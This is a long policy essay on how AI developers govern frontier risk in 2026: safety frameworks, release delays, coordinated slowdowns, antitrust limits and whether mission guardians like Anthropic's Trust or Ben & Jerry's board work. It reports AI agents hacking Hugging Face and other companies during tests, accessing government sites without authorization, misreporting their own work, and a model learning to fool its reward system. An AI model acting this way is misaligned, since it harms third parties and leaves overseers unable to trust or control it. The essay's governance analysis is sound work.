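- The older document covers models that OpenAI uses internally, while the newer one mostly covers models it has released.
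- The Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for judging thresholds and safeguards appears only in the older document.

OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* covers more kinds of danger than the Preparedness Framework. Its contents list includes harmful manipulation and loss of control, which are not tracked categories in the older framework. But it leaves out the clearest instruction to stop, and the attack on Hugging Face showed that an unreleased OpenAI model can be dangerous.

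The Preparedness Framework had a different weakness. In 2025, OpenAI did not specify what safeguards a Critical model would need, but promised to update the framework before any model reached that level. On September 1, 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached Critical for cyberattacks. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI still had not updated the framework, and it had restarted its largest training run four days earlier. OpenAI did apply extra safeguards, such as isolated test environments and stronger protection for the model's weights. But it had to choose them while customers were waiting for the model, and writing safeguards down earlier is meant to avoid that pressure.

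OpenAI had announced in August that it would revise the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead, a significant burden for a company short of chips. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from training to internal use, and another before release. These practices are stricter than those in the 2025 framework. However, OpenAI wrote that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which leaves unclear when the group must be involved. The Frontier Governance Framework seems to have changed even less. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) describes only one revision, a September change to the formatting of the framework's web page.

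### Which promises a government can enforce

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Developers choose their own thresholds and can change them if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The law therefore makes it harder for developers to break their commitments quietly, but they can still withdraw them easily.

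This gives companies a reason to put their weaker promises in the document that the law covers. OpenAI's two frameworks fit that pattern. Anthropic also handles legal requirements in separate documents, and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A company could still face legal action over the more ambitious document. SB 53 bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and investors in a listed company can sue over false statements that affected the share price.

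The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a code of practice that they can use to show compliance. Under the code, a signatory must not go ahead with a model unless it judges the risks acceptable. The developer again writes the criteria, but the European Commission can question them, restrict a model's sale in Europe, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion.

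Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits, so a company is no longer the only judge of whether it has followed its framework. An auditor can catch a company that skips a test it promised to run, but cannot do much about a threshold the company set too high. The Institute for Security and Technology reports that OpenAI wants Congress to base a national law on SB 315, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

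### The argument that stopping alone does not help

Anthropic's reason for abandoning its unconditional promise is one version of an argument that most developers make. It runs roughly as follows:

1. If one developer stops, at least one rival will continue.
2. The developer that stops loses customers, money and researchers, and with them its influence over how other companies and governments handle AI.
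3. Stopping alone therefore does not reduce the total risk, and may increase it.

Whether this is right depends on how long the delay is compared with the developer's lead. Suppose a developer finishes a model on January 1, three months before a less careful rival finishes an equally capable one. A lead of that size is realistic. Dario Amodei wrote that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to a paraphrase in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He also called a six-week delay "very substantial", according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

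If the developer waits two months to improve its safeguards, it releases the model on March 1 and is still a month ahead. The rival keeps working, consistent with the first premise, but has nothing to sell until April. The argument fails in this case because the developer loses two months of sales but very little influence, and the public avoids the danger for two months and then gets a safer model.

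If the developer waits six months, it releases the model on July 1. Nobody sells such a model until April, when the careless company releases one. For the next three months that company is the only seller, and customers may switch to it and stay.

An invented risk score helps to compare the options. Suppose the developer's model scores 2 points for each month it is on sale if released at once, but 1 point if the developer first spends at least two months on safeguards. The rival's model scores 3 points a month. Criminals use the least protected model available, so the risk from misuse each month is the highest score on the market, not the sum. With no delay, the total for the year is 3 months at 2 points plus 9 months at 3 points, or 33.

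| Assumption | No delay | Two months | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse, and the rival ignores the developer | 33 | 28 | 27 |
| Misuse, but the rival improves to 2 points if the developer is already selling a model when it launches | 24 | 19 | 27 |
| Accidents, where each model adds its own risk | 51 | 37 | 33 |

The two-month delay is safer than an immediate release under every assumption. The six-month delay is the safest choice in two rows and the most dangerous in the other, so the case against it depends on the second premise, that the developer has influence it would lose by waiting. Even when the longer delay helps against misuse, the extra four months lower the score by only one point, and the developer loses four more months of sales.

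The accident row matters because developers often discuss risk as though it were all misuse. If agents that a company is training escape and attack someone else's computers, the damage is no smaller because a worse model exists elsewhere. A developer that stops removes its own share of that risk, whatever its rivals do.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives some evidence for the second premise. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He writes that other companies then become much more interested in those practices, and that the effect is stronger when Anthropic is ahead. He has an obvious interest in believing this, because it is also an argument for Anthropic to stay ahead. A company can also publish its safety methods while it holds back the model, so it should not lose all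 of its influence by delaying.

The first premise, that rivals keep going when one company pauses, is only partly true. OpenAI paused some of its own training in 2026, but Google released four new models between mid-October and November 18, by Freedom Bunker's count. Delaying a release may even slow rivals down, because they study each new model and sometimes train their own on its answers.

The example leaves out what the developer does with a finished model while its release is delayed. If its researchers use the model to help build the next one, the company may keep or even extend its lead, which weakens the second premise. But internal use also risks accidents. Pausing training would avoid more of that risk than delaying release, but it would also delay every later model and so shrink the developer's lead faster.

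### Promises that depend on what rivals do

A company can answer the competition argument by promising to stop when stopping would help. Anthropic does this in an appendix to its policy. If it has a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses its threshold for automated research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as long as necessary to show that the risk is contained. The promise ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

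In the example, this promise might lead to the two-month delay but probably not the six-month one, which roughly matches the result from the risk scores. But it might not require even two months, because the rival is only three months behind and Anthropic has not said whether three months counts as "soon". The promise would not apply at all to a model that could help someone build a weapon but could not replace Anthropic's researchers.

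Anthropic also promises that if every competitor with a highly capable model has strong safeguards, it will match or exceed them, and will delay until it can. This promise does not apply if even one of those competitors lacks strong safeguards. If only one competitor has a better safeguard, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to catch up, but does not promise to delay.

OpenAI's right to relax its requirements works similarly, and in 2025 Google DeepMind also wrote that its use of some protections might depend on whether other developers adopted them. If all three companies are willing to be careful as long as the others are, they could all end up being careful, or all end up racing because each sees the others racing. They need a way to check on one another before such promises can do much good.

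OpenAI went further in its 2018 Charter, promising to stop competing with a safer project and assist it. It suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. If the rival in the example had made and kept this promise, it would stop its own work and help the leader, and the six-month delay would no longer let a careless company take the market.

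Nobody has seen OpenAI's promise work. OpenAI would decide for itself whether another project shared its values, cared enough about safety and was close enough to AGI. With several companies only a few months apart, it could reasonably deny that any one of them was the project to help. It would also have to explain to its investors and employees why their shares had lost most of their value. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI whether it still stands by the promise and what it has done to prepare. OpenAI could answer both questions before a rival gets close.

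### Amodei's proposal to slow down together

In September 2026 Amodei proposed a way for developers to slow down without losing ground to one another. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for thinking the matter had become urgent: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned group of agents could do. He was not asking anyone to stop training models. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each one safe, in three steps:

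1. Each company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that others can check whether it keeps its promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported. Elon Musk and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis also supported the plan, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI.

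On November 30 Amodei then outlined a law. He asked Congress to let the government block the training or use of a model whose capabilities had outgrown its safeguards. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* reports that he also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build its successor, and that he compared this wait to the control rod in a nuclear reactor. Such a law directly addresses the first premise, because American rivals would have to wait too.

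InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reported that Anthropic itself plans to wait only 14 days. The difference between 14 days and 60 is a fair measure of how much more cautious the company thinks it can be when everyone has to follow the same rule. Amodei also warned that a single company can endanger the public by going back on its voluntary commitments. He is right, and Anthropic's own policy shows how easily a company can do that.

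OpenAI published its own proposal within hours. Altman and Brockman want shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, so that companies are not put at a disadvantage for being more careful. They would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But according to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist conceded that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories, and the company left open who would enforce the limits.

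Critics object to Amodei's plan for different reasons. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that some safety experts think it would fail to stop the most dangerous advances, and that Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) doubts that the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic is calling for a slowdown while it leads the race.

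The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that strict rules would protect Anthropic from smaller companies that cannot afford to comply. It also reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, a sum that might make any firm reluctant to upset its client. These objections are stronger against a private agreement than against a law, because Congress could exempt small developers and have the government choose and pay the evaluators, while companies that agreed among themselves would have little reason to do either.

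### What competition law allows

Amodei acknowledged that some of the most useful coordination would be "legally challenging". American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and judges treat a plain agreement to produce less as one of the clearest violations. If OpenAI and Anthropic privately agreed not to release new models before July, their customers would have less choice and might pay more, which is the harm the law is meant to prevent.

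A good safety reason might not protect AI companies from antitrust law if they agree to slow down together. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap work would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to weigh that argument because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. Judges also have some reason to be suspicious of agreements to slow a technology. In 1969, the US Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of jointly slowing the development of pollution controls, which would have protected the public, by agreeing not to compete on them. The companies settled.

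A developer that delays a model on its own does not break antitrust law. Companies can also usually share test methods and warnings about security flaws with little legal risk, but agreeing on release dates or training speed is much riskier. Publicly promising to slow down if others do is safer than a private deal, though the Federal Trade Commission has sometimes treated an open invitation to competitors as unlawful. If OpenAI kept its promise to assist a rival, regulators would probably want to examine that arrangement too, because two of the leading developers would be joining forces.

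The government can remove most of this antitrust risk. Companies are allowed to lobby Congress together for a mandatory waiting period, and once it is law, they can follow it without any agreement among themselves. The Defense Production Act may be faster. It lets federal officials approve voluntary agreements between competitors for national defense, which gives the participants a defense against antitrust suits.

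## Have developers delayed or restricted releases when it cost them money?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both held models back without waiting for a law or an agreement with rivals. Most of the known cases date from 2026. Some probably cost the company a lot of money, though outsiders can rarely tell how much. There is little public evidence that a mission guardian was involved.

### Early delays

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. It released only a small version because it feared people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released the full model nine months later. OpenAI gave up little by waiting, since it had no products to sell yet. Some researchers thought the warning was mostly publicity. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical blog post, still treats the warning as the first of many that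 conveniently came near a launch or a fundraising round. It points out that Dario Amodei led the research team that built GPT-2.

Anthropic's first delay probably cost far more. Amodei said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that the company held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure whether such a new technology was safe. During the delay, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million users in about two months. ChatGPT was already widely known when Claude came out in March 2023.

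The founders gave up this opportunity in 2022, when nobody at Anthropic could have known how big that market would be. But no government had asked them to wait, no accident had forced them to, and they did not yet answer to the Trust, which was set up in 2023.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. It said it had spent more than six months making the model safer, though some of that time would have gone into ordinary product work anyway. OpenAI also launched ChatGPT on an older model in the meantime, and its success probably made it easier to wait to release GPT-4.

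### The model Anthropic kept from the public

In early April 2026 Anthropic said it would not release its new model, Claude Mythos, to the public because of cybersecurity concerns, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks*. It instead gave selected organizations a preview version so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. In June it released Claude Fable 5 to ordinary customers, with filters that block prohibited hacking. It gave Mythos 5, which runs without those filters, only to chosen partners. An unauthorized group still gained access to Mythos on the day of the announcement, according to Tech Trenches.

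Amodei later wrote on X that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That is plausible, because a developer can charge the most for a model while nobody else sells one as good, and the four-month delay used up much of that time.

Anthropic's sales still more than doubled while most customers could not buy its best model. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) links to a report of $33.2 billion in revenue for the first nine months of 2026. Third-quarter sales were about $17 billion, almost 50% more than in the second quarter, which implies roughly $11.5 billion for the second quarter and a little under $5 billion for the first.

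They might have grown faster with Mythos on sale. But Anthropic was also short of computing power. If older Claude models were already using all its chips, a public release would mostly have moved customers from those models to Mythos, and withholding it would have lost the company only the higher price it could have charged. A chip shortage reduces the revenue a company loses by restricting a large model, and also gives the company a reason unrelated to safety for doing so.

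The Trust probably did not force this decision, because its appointees did not become a majority of Anthropic's board until April 14, after the company had announced the restriction.

### OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face attack

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI then stopped several kinds of work, which it described in August in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026):

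- It immediately stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, and restarted them one by one.
- It paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.
- It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, until August 28.

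OpenAI wrote that the new security work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure.

The pause cost OpenAI money, but it came after the accident. OpenAI then faced possible lawsuits, new regulation and nervous customers, so a company that cared only about money might have paused too.

The weeks before the attack are stronger evidence, and OpenAI did badly. On June 27 its staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping the test "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain. On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched the server and resumed testing three days later. Stopping at either point would very likely have cost less than the August pause, but nobody outside the company was watching then and the harm was still hypothetical.

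### Slowing and restricting Astra

OpenAI's handling of its next model, GPT-6 Astra, is stronger evidence that the company will slow down before something goes wrong. On August 7, OpenAI said that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks and that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), so there is no sign that the government ordered it.

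Axios reported that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required the slowdown, so this is one of the few cases where a written rule visibly affected the outcome.

The delay was short. OpenAI began rolling out Astra in early September, about four weeks after the warning. No one can measure the delay precisely, because OpenAI had not announced a planned release date.

The restriction on Astra's hacking abilities has lasted longer. At first OpenAI let only a small group of testers use the most advanced cyber functions, and planned to give access to more people who defend computer systems. It also trained the ordinary version to refuse to help with forbidden hacking. In tests that tried to trick the model into helping, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model.

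OpenAI warned that the extra checks would sometimes stop legitimate work, including long tasks that seem to have nothing to do with security. A customer whose agent stops partway through an overnight task has a reason to try a competitor.

OpenAI did not mention the Foundation or its Safety and Security Committee in either post about these decisions. The committee reportedly has the final say on Astra, so it presumably agreed to the release, but that does not show it asked for any of the delay.

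### A finished model that never came out

When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it gave its clearest example of giving up a product that was nearly ready to sell. The company had planned to launch the model in October in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, but announced on September 28 that it would not, because of problems its own researchers had found.

Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing hard tasks without help, but worse in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it went ahead without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

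A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorization. It set no date for restarting and said it would do so only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

OpenAI lost whatever the upgrade would have earned before a better model replaced it. That may not be much, since customers could keep using the original Astra and OpenAI expected its next models to be more capable. The faults were also commercial problems, because a business does not want to pay for a coding agent that falsely claims to have tested its work or changes files it was told to leave alone. Releasing the model could have damaged customers' trust and lost OpenAI more business than it brought in.

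The timing makes the motive even harder to determine. The announcement came the day before OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was due at a White House meeting on AI, when the industry was under pressure to show it could control its models. Beaumont attributes the decision to the researchers' concerns and does not mention the committee.

### Pauses that Anthropic disclosed later

Anthropic has paused work several times without the public learning of it until afterward. In mid-August, the company said that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted this with OpenAI's pause. But two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped some of its work.

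After learning in July that its models had broken into real computer systems during tests, Anthropic suspended outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model trains, for several weeks. By the end of August most of this training had resumed, but some environments still needed human review. Pausing some environments is different from pausing a model, but the news in mid-August gave the impression that only OpenAI had stopped anything.

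Some of the earlier decisions were more impressive because no public incident had prompted them. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after it saw signs that the model was learning to fool its reward system. In April, it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments, such as tasks that a model could pass by cheating, and put those environments back into use only after fixing them.

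That spring Anthropic also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. This was a sacrifice for a company competing for business customers, but it was also partly an investment, since a model that cheats is a worse product and a stolen model helps competitors.

Competition continued to influence what Anthropic released. A week after Amodei asked the industry to slow down in his September essay, three people told Reuters that the company was considering a new model to counter the momentum OpenAI had gained from Astra (*Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 came out on September 22. The release did not break a promise, because Amodei had asked for everyone to slow down together, but it suggests that Anthropic was unwilling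 to fall behind in the meantime.

### Six weeks before the next model

On November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei described three decisions that press reports sometimes ran together:

- Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks.
- It paused the general release of some new models until it could improve the filters that catch misuse.
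- It limited its own employees' use of one new model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring.

Anthropic announced a six-week delay for its latest frontier model, and Amodei called such delays "costly" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). He said that no security or safety incident had caused the delay (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The delay gives the company time to move staff to safety work and to set up computing systems that make models harder to steal.

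At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic sells about $1.3 billion of its services a week. If the next model would raise sales by 20%, which is a guess, releasing it six weeks late loses the company 20% of $7.8 billion, or roughly $1.6 billion. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company has continued smaller research projects, so it may make up some of the time and the loss could be smaller.

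Investors did not seem worried. Tech Trenches reports that the shares rose about 7% on the day of the announcement. At a valuation of around $1.3 trillion, the gain was roughly $85 billion, more than fifty times the estimated loss. It also acknowledges that index funds had to buy the stock that day for an unrelated reason, so nobody can say how much of the rise was due to the essay.

Its main complaint is that outsiders cannot check the delay, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and the company alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. It also argues that Anthropic disclosed the same delay twice. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, the October prospectus had already disclosed that the company put off training a new model for more than a month to protect it from theft, and warned that such pauses could delay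 revenue. The two accounts probably describe the same delay, which Anthropic presented to investors as a risk and to the public as leadership.

That repetition makes the claim more believable because stockholders can sue a company that lies in a prospectus. For this reason, the blog accepts that Anthropic did postpone something. The outside evaluators now working inside the company, including the testing organizations METR and SecureBio, could also confirm the dates if Anthropic let them publish what they saw.

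Tech Trenches makes a stronger case about the size of the sacrifice. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading, so customers could buy new models that quarter. Most of the announced delay applied to a model that did not exist yet.

### Losing the Pentagon's business

Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department tested whether the company would lose business rather than drop a safety condition, although it did not involve a decision about releasing a model. Anthropic had already sold Claude to the military, and the two sides disagreed about what the military could do with it.

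In early 2026 the Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human control. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by sanctioning the company under two supply-chain laws, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. Anthropic challenged the sanctions in court.

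The contract was worth up to $200 million, a little over two days of Anthropic's average sales in the first half of 2026. The sanctions could have cost Anthropic much more, because companies that work for the military might also have had to stop using Claude. Anthropic told the court that it could lose billions of dollars in revenue that year. In October it still listed the Pentagon among the risks to investors (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

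Anthropic's refusal is better evidence that a developer was willing to lose money than most of the delays are. The government was pushing Anthropic to give in, so government pressure cannot explain the refusal. The threat was public, and the company could have ended it by agreeing. Anthropic may have gained some goodwill among recruits and customers, but it could hardly have expected that goodwill to be worth billions.

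The refusal is still weak evidence about the Trust, whose appointees were a minority of the board in early 2026. It also does not show that Anthropic would hold back a model if doing so cost a similar amount, because a delayed release affects every customer rather than just one.

### A delay at a company without a guardian

Meta has no trust or nonprofit that can overrule its investors, and Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of its votes. In September he said that Meta, too, had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. ETV Bharat reported this in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He also implied that the industry did not need to slow down together.

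Weeks earlier, one of Meta's Muse models had hacked another company after a mistake in a test environment gave it internet access, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Meta therefore had much the same reasons to be careful as OpenAI and Anthropic, and it reacted similarly.

A delay alone therefore cannot show that a mission guardian works. If companies with and without one all become more cautious after their models attack somebody, the attacks may explain the caution. Better evidence would be a company with a guardian waiting while a similar company without one went ahead, or a guardian stopping a model release that the executives wanted. Zico Kolter's testimony about two formal requests for delay comes closest to the second. He gave it in May 2026, before any of OpenAI's 2026 decisions described above.

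### Other reasons to wait

Most of the 2026 decisions had at least one plausible motive besides concern for the public:

| Decision | Another reason to do it | Known role of a guardian |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Mythos | Too few chips to serve everyone | None |
| OpenAI pauses training in August | Fear of lawsuits after an attack | None |
| OpenAI slows and restricts Astra | Liability if customers use it for hacking | Reported final say on release, but no known request for delay |
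| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | An unreliable product, and a White House meeting the next day | None |
| Anthropic postpones training | Protecting its own trade secrets | None |
| Meta delays a Muse model | Reputation after its own hacking incident | Meta has no guardian |

Delaying a dangerous model for fear of a lawsuit protects the public just as well as delaying it on principle. But the motive helps predict what a company will do next time. A developer that waited because it lacked chips will stop waiting when the chips arrive, and one that feared bad publicity may take more risks with a model that few people have heard of.

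In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts the company and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances force its decision in ways that are hard to see. This is a fair summary of Anthropic's record, and the same could be said of OpenAI.

Cases are most informative when the developer's other motives favored going ahead. The Defense Department dispute and the 2022 delay of Claude are therefore more informative than anything that happened after the attack on Hugging Face. Both involved Anthropic and came before the Trust could elect most of the company's board, so they are evidence about the founders' values, which Anthropic's structure now relies on heavily.

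None of these cases comes close to the hardest test, which would be holding back a finished model for a year while losing customers to a rival or running out of money. No developer has publicly done that. In 2026 both companies had strong sales, and investors were eager to give them more money.

### Decisions that nobody announces

Companies can publicize a decision to delay a model, but they usually say nothing when they consider a delay and decide against it. The public record therefore includes most of the decisions that make developers look careful and few of the others.

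OpenAI's decisions to continue testing in June and July became public only because the agents later attacked another company, which reported the attack to the police. If the agents had stopped on their own, probably nobody outside OpenAI would have heard about the warnings. KTVU reports that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test in May 2026, and that Google disclosed this in September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal. People at Google presumably discussed in those four months whether to change anything, but outsiders don't know what they decided.

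Some delays also stay hidden. Anthropic waited six months to mention the three days of training it had discarded, and other developers may have done similar things without disclosing them. Hidden delays would make the industry look less careful than it is, though companies have more reason to hide carelessness than caution.

Even sworn testimony is hard to interpret without knowing how many models raised serious doubts. Delaying two models would suggest strict oversight if OpenAI's committee had serious doubts about three, but lax oversight if it had serious doubts about thirty. Kolter gave the number of formal requests, but OpenAI has not published how many models the committee had serious doubts about.

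## Do guardians who can overrule investors protect a company's mission?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Trust have too short a public record to show whether mission guardians work, so some of the evidence has to come from older companies. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) looked for other businesses that have outside investors but are run partly by people those investors did not choose, to serve a mission that sharply conflicts with profit. They found only one, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, and think the arrangement failed badly.

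### Too little or too much

Most critics worry that guardians will do too little. Guardians earn nothing extra by protecting the public, while founders, investors and employees with shares press them to approve the next product.

Fried and Reiter agree, but they add the opposite danger. An ordinary director who makes a terrible decision can lose the next election, but guardians who choose their own successors answer to nobody. A company also cannot pay guardians for results, because nobody can measure a benefit to humanity the way an accountant measures profit. Guardians may therefore do something drastic that hurts investors, and the reaction may leave the mission worse off, a combination Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

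Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. He does not name the dispute or the side that hired him.

### An ice cream company with two bosses

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and used it to promote progressive causes. By 1999 the company's share price had fallen by almost half from its peak, which attracted buyers. The consumer goods company Unilever won in 2000 with an offer of $43.60 a share (van den Hoek, 2025, *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*). Cohen and a group of investors had offered $38.

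To get the deal, Unilever accepted an unusual board on which it would appoint two of the 11 directors. The other nine would choose their own successors, and Unilever could not remove them.

The agreement divided power by subject. The board was primarily responsible for the social mission and the integrity of the brand, and could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably thought would damage the brand. Unilever controlled finance and operations and appointed the chief executive, to whom all the staff ultimately reported. As van den Hoek points out, the agreement included no way to settle a conflict between the two sides.

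For about twenty years, Unilever and Ben & Jerry's independent board settled their conflicts privately. In 2008, for example, the chief executive wanted to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The board objected that this would devastate the local economy, and the board says Unilever backed down. Van den Hoek concludes that the board was "surprisingly resilient" and protected the mission far better than Unilever's contractual promises did.

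### The decision on Israel

Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had made and sold Ben & Jerry's under license since the late 1980s. He also sold it in territories that Israel captured in 1967. In July 2020 Ben & Jerry's board, under its chair Anuradha Mittal, told management to plan to end sales in Israeli settlements there. But Israeli law forbids companies from refusing customers because of where they are, so Zinger could hardly stop selling in the settlements without leaving Israel.

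On July 19, 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew its agreement with its Israeli licensee when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive included a statement in the announcement that the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board had not agreed to that wording and complained to NBC News.

Politicians from both American parties criticized the decision, and several states sold their pension funds' Unilever investments. New York's fund had held $111 million of the stock. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts the states' total sales at almost $1 billion.

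Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value within a very short period. However, it had also published disappointing results that week, and rising commodity prices were cutting into its expected profit margins. Gioino gives a larger loss of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, but that includes the effects of other events, such as investors' bad reaction in January 2022 to Unilever's failed attempt to buy the consumer health business of the drug company GSK. Neither source estimates how much of the fall the ice cream dispute caused.

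In June 2022 Unilever settled Zinger's lawsuit by giving him the permanent right to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The directors had tried to end those sales, but after the settlement Zinger no longer needed a license from them.

### How the owners got rid of the guardians

The board sued Unilever over the transfer and settled in December 2022. Unilever agreed to give $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups that Mittal would choose, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. It later agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on Palestinian almonds or direct help for the farmers. Fried and Reiter see this as directors using their power to extract money for favored causes. But these agreements were a partial success for directors who wanted to help Palestinians, so it is a little too strong to say that they achieved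 the opposite of their aims.

After the settlement, Unilever refused to fund two of the groups Mittal picked, and an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. The board sued again in November 2024, accusing Unilever of breaking the settlement and blocking its public statements. Unilever then dismissed Ben & Jerry's chief executive, and Greenfield quit during the dispute.

In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands into a new listed company, Magnum, and kept a 19.9% stake. Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, which disqualified Mittal and two others. The other independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the owner's two appointees on the board.

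The former directors are challenging the new rules in court. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity funded by the brand, joined the case in March 2026 after Magnum stopped funding it, according to Marrow's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*. Magnum says that its changes follow the merger agreement and that it is committed to funding the charity. In August a federal judge dismissed major parts of the claims against Unilever, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026).

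Fried and Reiter describe these directors as "fully insulated" from investors, yet a new owner removed them all within weeks. Fried and Reiter respond that the removal may have been illegal, and that for more than four years everyone had acted as if nobody could remove the directors. Even so, the guardians in this case seem to have been as weak as they were reckless, because they could make an announcement but the owner controlled the staff, the money and eventually the bylaws.

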